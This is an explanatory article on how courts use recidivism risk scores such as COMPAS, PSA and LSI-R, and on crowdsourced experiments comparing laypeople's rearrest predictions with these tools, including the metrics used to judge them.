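# How people use recidivism risk scores: evidence from crowdsourced experiments

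## Risk scores in court and how experiments test their use

A recidivism risk score estimates how likely a person is to offend again, or in practice to be arrested again, within a fixed period. Courts, probation services and parole boards get these scores from risk assessment instruments, which are checklists or statistical models that turn facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, into a number or category. These instruments are common in the United States, and *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (Räz, 2022) describes one that officials in Switzerland and Germany use. In all these settings, an official still makes the decision. Since 2018, researchers have studied how people use the scores, often by paying online workers to predict rearrests with and without seeing a score.

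### Where a score enters a criminal case

Judges now use recidivism risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, what conditions to set, such as bail, and what sentence to impose after a conviction. Parole boards use them when considering early release, and supervising officers use them when deciding how closely to watch someone on probation or parole. Probation and parole departments used the scores first, to plan supervision and treatment, and sentencing judges began using them later. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine states whose judges received such scores at sentencing.

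In one well-documented Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which showed his risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism as three bars on a scale of one to ten, all of them high. The report also included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether a person goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, as reasons for ruling out probation.

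Loomis appealed, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court held that a judge may weigh a COMPAS score as one factor, but that the score "cannot be determinative". It also ordered that any presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment carry written cautions, including that the company keeps its weighting of the factors secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately places minority offenders in the higher-risk groups. In her concurrence, Chief Justice Patience Drake Roggensack added that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

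That line is easier to draw than to police. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Perhaps so, but nobody can hold the hearing again with the score removed, and a judge may not know the answer either. An experimenter can do something close to it, by giving the same case to many people and showing the score to only some of them. (Records from courts that began using scores at a known date offer another route, with other weaknesses.)

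### COMPAS and two other instruments

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a product of Equivant, formerly called Northpointe. According to Räz, its questionnaire has 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Only some of the answers count toward the general recidivism score. That scale has 25 items, according to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), and its main components are prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. A regression model fitted to past cases weights the items and adds them up.

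The software then compares the sum with those of a norm group, a large sample of people whom agencies have already assessed, and reports which tenth of that group the person falls into. A score of 4 means that roughly 30% of the norm group looks less risky and 60% more risky. Because the score is a rank, an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offence. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Each agency chooses its norm group, so the same answers can produce different scores in different places. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and encourages them to override it when they do.

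The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is used only at the pretrial stage. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and APPR, an organisation that helps local courts adopt it, publishes the whole scoring system in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine factors, which cover the person's age, current case and record of convictions, jail or prison sentences and missed hearings. Points for these factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The PSA itself makes no recommendations, and each locality writes its own table linking scores to conditions of release. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users. It also states that the final decision always lies with the judge, who typically also has the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence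 and often the arguments of both sides.

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) is a corrections tool that dates from 1995 and requires an interview, according to *Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R)*, a profile for practitioners from the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse. It has 54 items and takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to the publisher's page, MHS's *Level of Service Inventory-Revised*, which describes it as a survey of facts relevant to decisions about supervision and treatment. MHS now advises buyers to choose the LSI-R's successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. Much of what the LSI-R covers can change, such as employment, housing, companions and attitudes, so an officer can use the result to plan help as well as to estimate risk.

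### The Broward County data, and what rearrest measures

Most of what outsiders know about COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, comes from one county in Florida. The news organisation ProPublica wanted to test the tool for racial bias and chose Broward County because it is large, used COMPAS in pretrial release and is in a state with strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They then published the criminal histories, COMPAS scores and any new arrests of thousands of people, which is nearly everything a prediction experiment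 needs. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to spur research on algorithmic fairness, and many of the crowdsourced experiments take their cases from the same data.

The outcome in that file is rearrest, which is a poor measure of reoffending. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested for offences they did not commit. Because policing is uneven, these errors can bias comparisons between groups rather than only adding noise. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 45% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 24% and 18%. A tool that predicts rearrest accurately on average will rate the more heavily policed group as more dangerous, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

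Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, concede that an unbiased predictor of rearrest may still be a biased predictor of offending. They respond that they ask participants only about rearrest, which is a fair but limited defence. All such experiments score predictions against arrest records, so a participant who corrected for uneven policing would score lower.

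### A typical experiment, step by step

Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with most of the features common in this literature. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and admitted only workers in the United States with at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Of the 1,438 people who started, about 900 failed an attention check, a vignette that looked like the others but included a sentence revealing the right answer. The final sample was 531 people.

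Each participant judged 40 people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. A short paragraph, called a vignette, described each person using the same kinds of facts as the tool, except for counts of past arrests by type of crime. Participants estimated the likelihood, from 0 to 100%, that the person was rearrested within three years of release, and also answered yes or no to whether the person was rearrested. For the first 14 cases, participants worked alone and learned the true outcome after each answer. This outcome feedback gives people a sense of how common rearrest is.

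For the next 25 cases, participants stopped receiving feedback and saw the tool's estimate. The researchers had built the tool themselves from Pennsylvania records, and they told participants how it worked and how well its percentages matched actual outcomes. They randomly assigned about half the participants to see the estimate together with the vignette. The others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise both answers.

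Participants who finished received $1.50, plus a bonus of up to 20 cents for each of the 25 cases. The bonus depended on giving a correct yes-or-no answer in 12 cases and an accurate probability estimate in the other 13. The total bonus averaged $3.37 per participant, and sessions averaged 28 minutes.

Other teams change nearly all of these settings. Some show participants a probability, while others show a score band or just a yes or no. Some ask for only one kind of answer. The number of cases and the rules for how participants are paid also differ.

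Researchers have used this set-up to study both whether people can predict as accurately as the tool without its help and what they do when they see its estimate. The best-known result on the first question, from 2018, is that crowd workers were about as accurate as COMPAS. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. People who are as accurate as a tool on their own may ignore its score, copy it, or combine it with what they already know, and researchers can find out which only by showing them the score.

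### The measures

ProPublica's counts for 7,214 Broward County defendants give actual values for several of the measures. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

| | Low score (1–4) | Medium or high score (5–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,216 | 2,035 |

*Accuracy* is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out correct. Here it is (2,681 + 2,035) / 7,214, or 65%. That figure means little without the base rate, which is the share of the whole group with a new arrest. The base rate in this table is 45%, so someone who answered "no" for every defendant would be right 55% of the time. With a base rate of 10%, the same answer would be right 90% of the time. The 61% often cited as the accuracy of COMPAS is actually the share of people with medium or high scores who had a new arrest.

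The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had flagged, here 1,282 / (2,681 + 1,282), or 32%. ProPublica's central finding was that this rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. But among flagged defendants, about the same share of each group had a new arrest, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants. By ProPublica's counts, 51% of all the Black defendants and 39% of all the white defendants had a new arrest. When groups differ like that, a score that tracks rearrest will put a larger share of the group with the higher rearrest rate above any given cut-off, including more of those who are not rearrested. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias, and much of the argument since has been over which of these comparisons should count as fairness.

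*AUC*, the area under the curve, does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen person without one. If two people with a new arrest were rated 70% and 40%, and two without were rated 50% and 20%, the order is right in three of the four possible pairs (all but 40% against 50%), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Northpointe's guide calls values from 0.65 to 0.69 modest to moderate and those from 0.70 to 0.75 moderate to strong. ProPublica found 0.66 for the ten-point COMPAS score on a closely related measure. Because AUC depends only on order, halving every estimate would leave it unchanged.

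*Calibration* is how closely a tool's estimates match actual rates. If a well-calibrated tool gives 200 people a 30% chance of rearrest, about 60 of them should be rearrested. COMPAS scores are ranks, so anyone checking their calibration must first attach an expected rate to each score. A 2012 validation study by New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) did this for people on probation. The actual rearrest rate rose from 9.1% at score 1 to 64.1% at score 10, and was close to the expected rate at every score. More than a third of the people with the top score were not rearrested.

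The *Brier score* grades a single probability estimate. It is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a new arrest, 0 for none), so lower is better. An estimate of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the arrest happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Experimenters like to base pay on it because participants do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A participant who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.30 if they report 100%, and 0.25 if they report 50%.

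*Influence*, which psychologists call weight of advice, measures how far a person moves toward the tool:

influence = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first says 60%, sees that the tool's estimate is 40%, and revises to 52%. Influence is (52 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.4, meaning the participant closed 40% of the gap. Influence is 0 if the participant doesn't revise and 1 if they fully adopt the tool's estimate. The formula can produce extreme values when the two estimates start close together, since a three-point shift across a one-point gap gives an influence of 3. Fogliato and colleagues exclude cases with a gap of five points or less when calculating influence. Influence also can't be calculated for participants who see the score immediately, because they never give a first estimate without it.

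### Trust, reliance and good reliance

None of these numbers measures trust, meaning what participants think of the tool, so researchers ask about it. Fogliato and colleagues stopped their participants three times to ask how confident they were, how accurate they thought they had been, how much they trusted the tool and how much they had used it. Researchers measure reliance from the predictions themselves, using influence or how often people switch a "yes" to a "no" after seeing the tool's estimate. Trust and reliance may not match. Decades of psychology suggest that people often describe their own thinking badly, and someone who says they have little faith in a score may still move toward it. The sentencing judge's account of the Loomis decision is also a self-report.

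A participant can agree with a risk tool without relying on it. Both may predict that a man with twelve prior arrests will be rearrested, and the participant would have made the same prediction from his record alone. To detect reliance, an experimenter needs either the participant's prediction from before they saw the score or a comparison group that never saw it.

A person who copies the tool every time has an influence of 1 and repeats all its mistakes, which on the Broward data means 65% accuracy and the same 1,282 false alarms. To do better, the person has to override the tool in the right cases. Suppose the tool gets 65 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right and a participant overrides ten of them, about the share that Northpointe expects of its users. If the participant chooses those ten no better than at random, then on average 6.5 correct predictions become wrong, 3.5 wrong ones become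 correct, and accuracy falls to 62%. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct the tool's errors, which make up just over a third of the cases.

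## Laypeople compared with COMPAS in 2018

People can improve on a risk score only if they can spot some of its mistakes, so it matters how well they predict without one. The best-known measurement comes from *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). After reading ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, Julia Dressel, a student at Dartmouth College, and Hany Farid, a computer science professor there, tried to build a fairer tool and failed. Dressel said in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* that they then noticed everyone assumed such tools predict better than people, but could find no research that proved it.

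Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who specialise in risk assessment, argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that Dressel and Farid had missed research going back to the 1920s in which formulas beat professional judgement. The evidence on recidivism specifically was thinner. One review of 136 studies of health and behaviour found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. But Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) note in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* that people and formulas were about equally accurate in the review's three recidivism studies with accuracy figures.

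### The experiment

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in the Broward County file and divided them into twenty sets of fifty. Twenty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each set, for a total of 400 participants and 20,000 predictions. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020) later repeated the experiment and describe the procedure in detail in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* Each vignette gave seven facts: the defendant's sex and age, the charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanor charges. A line underneath explained the charge. The vignette omitted the defendant's race and COMPAS score.

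Participants then answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" The answer key was based on recorded arrests, so a participant who correctly predicted that a defendant would commit a crime was marked wrong if the defendant was not arrested.

After each answer, participants saw whether they were correct and their accuracy so far. They earned $1 for finishing and another $5 if they got more than 65% right. Three questions were attention checks (one mentioned California's nickname and then asked whether California had a nickname), and the researchers excluded the data of anyone who missed any of the three.

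### One person or a majority of twenty

The average participant was right 62.1% of the time. The median participant was right 64% of the time, or in 32 of 50 cases, one short of the bonus. COMPAS correctly predicted the outcome for 65.2% of the same 1,000 defendants. Just under half of them had a new arrest, so predicting no new arrest for everyone would have been right 52% or 53% of the time.

In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) reports that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, and takes this spread as a warning against relying on any one person. Much of the spread is probably due to chance, because each participant judged only 50 cases. If all 400 participants had a true accuracy of 62%, chance alone would have spread their results from about 42% to 82%.

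To compare the typical participant with COMPAS, Dressel and Farid took the median accuracy within each set of fifty defendants and averaged the twenty medians. The average was 62.8%, slightly but statistically significantly below COMPAS (P = 0.045). They also pooled the answers, counting a defendant as a predicted reoffender if most of the twenty participants said yes. The majority was right about 67.0% of defendants, or 18 more out of 1,000 than COMPAS, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.85).

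So COMPAS was more accurate than the typical individual and matched the majority vote. The claim that COMPAS is "no more accurate" than laypeople fits the majority result much better, and Holsinger and colleagues complain that the paper plays down the individual result. They have a point, since a defendant normally faces one judge, not a vote of twenty. The majority vote shows how well a crowd can predict recidivism from these vignettes once individual errors cancel out.

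Pooling twenty people's predictions by majority vote helped surprisingly little. The majority was right 67% of the time, about what three people would achieve if each were right 62% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated. The chance that all three would be right is 0.62³ = 0.24, and the chance that exactly two would be right is 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 = 0.44, so their majority would be right 68% of the time. With twenty such people, the chance of at least eleven correct votes is 81%, and settling 10–10 ties by coin toss would raise the group's accuracy to 86%.

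The participants' errors were therefore largely shared. Tan and colleagues found that on average 80% of the twenty participants who judged a defendant gave the same answer. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 63%. Everyone had read the same few facts, so almost all of them will misjudge a man with eight convictions who does not reoffend, and adding more voters will not correct that error.

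COMPAS made many of the same mistakes as the laypeople. Its predictions matched the majority's for 69.2% of the defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 55%. Tan and colleagues report that, among the defendants both predicted correctly, those who reoffended averaged 7.9 prior crimes and 30 years of age, while those who did not averaged 0.34 prior crimes and 41 years of age. Both were wrong about 18.9% of the defendants, whose ages and records were similar to those of the other defendants.

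The shared errors also bear on a criticism by Bansak. Courts often want a probability and not just a yes or no, so he treated the share of participants answering "yes" as the crowd's estimate, so that 18 votes out of 20 became 90%. The crowd's Brier score was 0.240, and answering 50% for every defendant would have scored only slightly worse, at 0.25. Too many votes were nearly unanimous, while the defendants' actual rearrest rates were much less extreme. Two statistical models that Bansak fitted to the same seven facts did significantly better. He concedes that Dressel and Farid never offered the vote shares as probabilities, and his models are not COMPAS, so his results support statistical prediction in general more than they support COMPAS itself.

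### Errors by race, and telling participants the race

Mallari and colleagues calculated error rates from the individual answers in the original data, without pooling them. They then repeated the experiment with new participants. The false negative rate in the table is the share of people arrested again for whom participants had predicted no new arrest.

| Individual predictions, race not shown | Original data | Repeat by Mallari and colleagues |
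|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all defendants | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy, Black defendants | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Accuracy, white defendants | 63.2% | 61.6% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 31.1% | 36.1% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 42.7% | 42.3% |

Participants were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but they more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. They wrongly predicted a new crime for nearly half of the Black defendants who had no new arrest, compared with under a third of the white defendants who had none. ProPublica had found the same pattern in COMPAS.

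These participants were not told the defendants' race. Dressel told IEEE Spectrum that Black defendants in the data had an average of 4.95 prior crimes and white defendants 2.59, so anyone who goes by the record will predict more new crimes for the Black defendants. Holsinger and colleagues object that, for a tool like COMPAS, such gaps follow mathematically from the groups' different rearrest rates. Farid replied that those rates may themselves reflect biased policing. Neither side disputes that the gap remains when people make predictions without the software and without being told a defendant's race.

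Another group of participants judged the same 1,000 defendants with race included in the vignette. Their majority vote was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% without race, and Dressel and Farid found no significant effect on accuracy or fairness. But Tan and colleagues found that, on a ten-point scale made from the votes, white defendants scored about 0.16 lower when participants knew their race, and other defendants about 0.14 higher. These differences are roughly a third of one vote out of twenty, and different people judged the two versions, so they may be noise.

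Mallari and colleagues doubted that race could matter so little and suspected that participants could easily overlook one word in a paragraph. They recruited 1,600 more workers, gave them no feedback, and showed some of them a photograph of a person matching the defendant's age, race and sex. Stating race in words alone again made no significant difference. Participants predicted a new crime for 55.1% of defendants when race was stated and 54.7% when it was not. Adding both the word and a photograph lowered the figure slightly, to 53.1%, where most people would have expected a rise. The drop was significant only among women.

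### Two facts instead of 137

Dressel and Farid also report that a linear predictor using only the defendant's age and total number of previous convictions is "nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137 features". A linear model gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results. On a graph of age against number of convictions, this model draws a straight line and predicts a new arrest for everyone on the side with younger people and longer records. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) still uses a model with these two facts for the same 1,000 defendants, because such sparse models do well on this data.

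Equivant, which sells COMPAS, called the study "highly misleading". The contrast between 2 and 137 features is certainly exaggerated, because relatively few of the answers that COMPAS collects contribute to the risk score, as Holsinger and colleagues point out.

Using more facts or more sophisticated models did not improve accuracy much. Dressel and Farid built several models using two to seven facts, and all of them levelled off at about the same accuracy, according to Science News' *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?*. A model that other researchers later fitted to these cases reached 68%. With the facts in the Broward County file, accuracy therefore seems limited to the high sixties.

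It is less clear why accuracy stops at that level. According to Bansak, rearrest may be inherently hard to predict, or the file may lack the facts that would help. Farid suspected that there might be no further signal to find. COMPAS collects much information that the vignettes leave out, yet it predicted no better than laypeople did. This only weakly supports Farid's suspicion, because so few of the COMPAS answers count toward its score. A new model fitted to Broward County cases might extract more predictive information from those answers.

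The low maximum accuracy also makes the tie between participants and COMPAS less impressive. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is about 52% accurate and the best model is 68% accurate, so every sensible method has to fall within a 16-point range. The average participant scored a little over three-fifths of the way up that range, and COMPAS about four-fifths. Their scores could have differed far more on data that allowed 90% accuracy.

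### How well the 62% has held up

Later researchers found nearly the same accuracy. Mallari and colleagues' replication found 61.7%, which was not significantly different from the original result. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury to judge 200 of the same defendants, and their average accuracy was 62.4%. They also cite an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and two colleagues that found 60.2% on the same task. In 2020, Lin, Jung and colleagues, in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found 64% when participants received feedback and 62% when they did not.

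All of these studies drew their cases from the Broward County file, and most used the same 1,000 people or a sample of them. Their close agreement shows that 62% is a reliable figure for laypeople reading short vignettes about these defendants, but not that it holds for other defendants or other ways of describing them.

### What the authors concluded, and what they could not test

Dressel and Farid wrote that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". That claim is too broad for a study of one tool in one county to support. They were more careful when they spoke about the study. Farid told IEEE Spectrum that they were not calling for anyone to abandon such software, only to use it carefully and openly. Dressel, in a talk summarised in Berkman Klein Center's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, said the lesson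 was not that people are as good as machines but that neither predicts very well, which the study's figures support.

Farid also told Popular Science that he worried a judge might give more weight to a score from complicated-sounding software than to the opinion of a dozen people online that the defendant is high risk, even if the two are equally accurate. No participant saw a COMPAS score, so the experiment does not show whether he is right, how people use the scores, or whether the scores would improve their predictions. There is some reason to expect only a modest improvement, because the participants' errors overlapped with those of COMPAS.

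The results also do not carry over directly to judges. Holsinger and colleagues argue that the design inflated participants' accuracy. The vignettes contained almost nothing except known predictors of reoffending, whereas a real case file mixes those with family history, victim statements and much else. Feedback taught participants which facts mattered, whereas judges rarely learn what happened to the people they released. Holsinger and colleagues also suspect that a task advertised as "Predicting Crime" attracted people with some background in the subject, and that the $5 bonus led others to use a search engine, though they have no evidence for this. An experiment can settle the objections about feedback and case files, and Lin and colleagues set out to do so. Scientific American reported that the original researchers had contested their results.

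## What happens without feedback, with rarer reoffending and with fuller case files

Sharad Goel, a computational social scientist at Stanford, did not dispute Dressel and Farid's finding when it came out in January 2018, but he disagreed that it made risk tools worthless. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reported his view that laypeople can compete with an algorithm once someone tells them which facts to look at. He thought the additional information judges get from witnesses and lawyers could make their predictions worse. Later that year, Holsinger and colleagues, who also objected to the feedback, wrote that the design had "loaded the deck" for laypeople.

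Goel tested this with Zhiyuan Lin and Jongbin Jung, also at Stanford, and Jennifer Skeem, a psychologist at Berkeley. They repeated the 2018 experiment and then varied whether participants received feedback, how common reoffending was among the people participants judged, and how much information the vignettes contained.

### Four sets of cases

The team used the same 1,000 Broward County defendants twice, once asking about any new arrest and once about a new violent arrest. They also added two datasets of people whom officials had assessed with the LSI-R, the longer interview-based tool.

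| | Broward, any arrest | Broward, violent arrest | Midwestern state | Southwestern state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | COMPAS | COMPAS | LSI-R | LSI-R |
| People in the file | 1,000 | 1,000 | 311 | 1,954 |
| Outcome | New arrest | New violent arrest | New arrest | Reincarceration |
| Base rate | 48% | 11% | 29% | 9% |
| Vignettes | Short | Short | Short or fuller | Short or fuller |

Each of the 645 participants judged 50 people, which gave 32,250 responses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or none and, in the two LSI-R experiments, to read short or fuller vignettes, which made twelve groups of 48 to 60 people. They ran the four experiments in close succession and let each worker take part in only one, but did not randomly assign participants to one of the four files. This makes comparisons between base rates weaker than those between feedback and no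 feedback, since the place, the people or the outcome changes along with the rate. The cleanest comparison of base rates is between the two Broward experiments, which used the same defendants and vignettes and differed only in the question.

Participants gave probabilities by choosing one of six ranges, from "almost certainly NOT arrested (1 to 16%)" to "almost certainly arrested (84 to 99%)", and then one of five values within it. The scale had no 50%, so the researchers could count every answer above the midpoint as a "yes" and every answer below it as a "no". These may differ from the yes-or-no answers participants would have given, because Fogliato and colleagues later found that people often predict a rearrest they consider less than 50% likely. Everyone earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $5 based on the Brier score, and pay averaged about $25 an hour.

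### The 2018 result again

On the original task, participants with feedback were right 64% of the time, those without it 62%, and COMPAS 65%. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, was right 68% of the time after the team fitted it to the other 6,214 defendants in the Broward file.

The 64% figure covers only the last ten of each participant's fifty answers, to allow for learning. That is 480 answers from 48 people, so the figure could easily be off by four points in either direction, and the two-point advantage over participants without feedback may be chance. Dressel and Farid's result therefore did not depend much on feedback. One likely reason is that participants had little to learn about how common rearrest was. The base rate was 48%, so anyone who assumed about half was already close.

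Lin and colleagues also found no one with a special talent for the task. According to the paper's supplement, they compared each of the 645 participants with the tool on the same cases, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin. Fifty cases are too few to show that any one person is a few points better than COMPAS. But if all the participants had been exactly as good as the tools, roughly 15 of them should have beaten the tools by a significant margin through chance alone.

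### When few people are rearrested

The results look very different for violent arrests, where COMPAS and the team's own model were both right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without feedback 60%.

The 29-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing how easy it is to score 89%. Of 1,000 people with a base rate of 11%, 110 have a new violent arrest and 890 do not. Someone who answers "no" every time, without reading any vignettes, scores 89% but identifies none of the 110. Lin and colleagues point out that COMPAS and their model were only about as accurate as this.

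Now suppose a participant answers "yes" for 430 people, including 70 of the 110. The participant is right about those 70 and 530 of the 890, for an accuracy of 60%. That is far less accurate than the person who read nothing, but the participant has found most of the people with a violent arrest, while raising 360 false alarms. Whether finding them justifies the false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. Accuracy can't show this because it counts every error the same.

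The two have different AUCs. The person who always says "no" gives everyone the same estimate, which ranks no one above anyone else, and so gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The participant with the 430 "yes" answers gets 0.62. AUC doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, which is nearly all that accuracy measures when the outcome is rare.

The real participants' estimates were certainly too high. Those without feedback were wrong in 40% of cases, and only 11% of cases involved a violent arrest. Even if participants missed all of those, the other 29 percentage points must be false alarms, so they gave a probability above 50% to at least about a third of the people who had no violent arrest. They were much better at ranking people by risk. Their AUC was lower than that of COMPAS, but participants who had read short vignettes ranked about as many reoffenders near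 the top as the tools did.

There is another reason to doubt that a court using COMPAS would get the 89%. Someone has to convert COMPAS ranks into probabilities before they can be scored this way, and any conversion that fits an 11% base rate will put nearly everyone below 50%. A judge who sees only an 8 and the word "high" has to make that conversion alone, and could overestimate the risk just as the participants did.

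### Why stating the base rate was not enough

The researchers had told participants the base rate explicitly and more than once. Participants still showed what psychologists call *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to judge a case by its details and give too little weight to how common the outcome is.

The base rate should strongly affect predictions. Suppose that 60% of the people who will be arrested again have a long record, as do 20% of those who will not. With a base rate of 48%, a group of 1,000 contains 288 people with long records who are arrested again and 104 who are not, so a long record means a 73% chance of a new arrest. With a base rate of 11%, the numbers are 66 and 178, and a long record means a 27% chance. The better answer to the same vignette is therefore "yes" in the first group and "no" in the second. Participants without feedback were about as accurate on violent arrests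 as on arrests of any kind (60% and 62%), as one would expect if they had answered both questions similarly.

They also had a financial reason to use the rate they were given. The team subtracted each Brier score from 1, so higher was better. Reporting 12% for every defendant would have earned an average of about 0.90 out of 1 per case, while staying near 50% earned about 0.75.

Telling participants the base rate had not made them less likely to predict a new violent arrest, but showing them the outcome of each case did. In a typical set of 50 defendants, 44 or 45 had no such arrest. Participants' accuracy rose over the session, especially where the base rate was low. Lin and colleagues had expected this because earlier research found that people often do take base rates into account when they experience them one outcome at a time. Some psychologists call a setting "kind" when outcomes are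 quick and clear, and "wicked" when they come late or never. A plausible explanation is that participants can accept a percentage as true of the group and still think that a particular defendant looks dangerous. Being marked wrong about several such defendants is harder to dismiss. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation against others.

It is also uncertain how much the participants learned. Anyone could move from 60% toward 83% just by saying "no" more often, without getting better at telling who was riskier. The researchers calculated AUC only for participants without feedback, because the others kept shifting their estimates during the session, so they did not measure whether feedback improved how participants ranked people by risk. They suspect ranking would be harder to teach. According to the supplement, participants' probability estimates did not match actual outcomes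 well even in their last ten answers.

### Fuller case files

In the two LSI-R experiments, the short vignette gave a person's age, sex and number of past arrests. The fuller one gave age, sex and ten sentences in random order, one for each area the LSI-R covers, such as education, employment, companions and substance use. Each sentence reflected a low, medium or high score in that area. For example, one sentence described a man with a drinking problem serious enough to interfere with his work.

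The additional facts did not distract people, although Goel had suspected they would, according to Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* Participants were about as accurate with the fuller vignettes as with the short ones, and so was the statistical model. Accuracy is a poor test here too, because very few people in these files had a better than even chance of reoffending. If a drinking problem and a lost job raise someone's estimated risk from 8% to 30%, the best yes-or-no prediction is still "no".

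The fuller files improved the model's ranking of people by risk (measured by AUC) by a statistically significant margin in both states, but did not significantly improve the participants' ranking. The team also considered an agency that can supervise only the riskier half of its caseload, and asked what share of the eventual reoffenders would be in that half. The figures below are for fuller vignettes and participants without feedback.

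| Who ranks the cases | Southwestern state (base rate 9%) | Midwestern state (base rate 29%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random order) | 50% | 50% |
| Participants | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| The team's model | 80% | 66% |

About 176 people in the southwestern file went back to prison or jail. The participants' ranking would put roughly 102 of them in the supervised half, compared with 130 for the LSI-R and 141 for the model. In the midwestern file, which has only about 90 reoffenders, the LSI-R would put four or five more of them in the supervised half than the participants would, so the evidence for the tool comes mainly from the larger file.

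Both comparisons put participants at some disadvantage. A full LSI-R assessment has 54 items, while participants read ten rather coarse sentences. The model had only the facts in the vignettes, but to predict each person's outcome, the researchers fitted it to the outcomes of everyone else in the same file. Its weights therefore reflected how much a drinking problem or a lack of work mattered among these particular people, which participants without feedback had to guess. The model's predictions still show that the ten sentences contained useful information and that participants got little out of it.

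The wording of the fuller vignettes may be another reason. The paper's introduction describes them as the short vignettes plus ten more facts, but its methods section lists only age, sex and the ten sentences. If the methods section is right, participants in this group saw a sentence such as "He has never been convicted of a prior offense" instead of the exact number of past arrests. This vaguer account of criminal history could have offset some of the benefit of the new facts. Outsiders can't easily check this because Lin, Jung and colleagues release the original LSI-R records only on request, for privacy reasons, as they explain in their public code repository, *recidivism predictions*.

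Press coverage sometimes merged these results with the ones for violent arrests. Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020) reported that algorithms were nearly 90% accurate and people about 60% when there were many factors to consider. Those two numbers come from the violent-arrest experiment, in which everyone read short vignettes. Participants without feedback were also less accurate than the tools in both LSI-R files, with short and fuller vignettes alike. The fuller vignettes did widen the gap in ranking between participants and the team's model.

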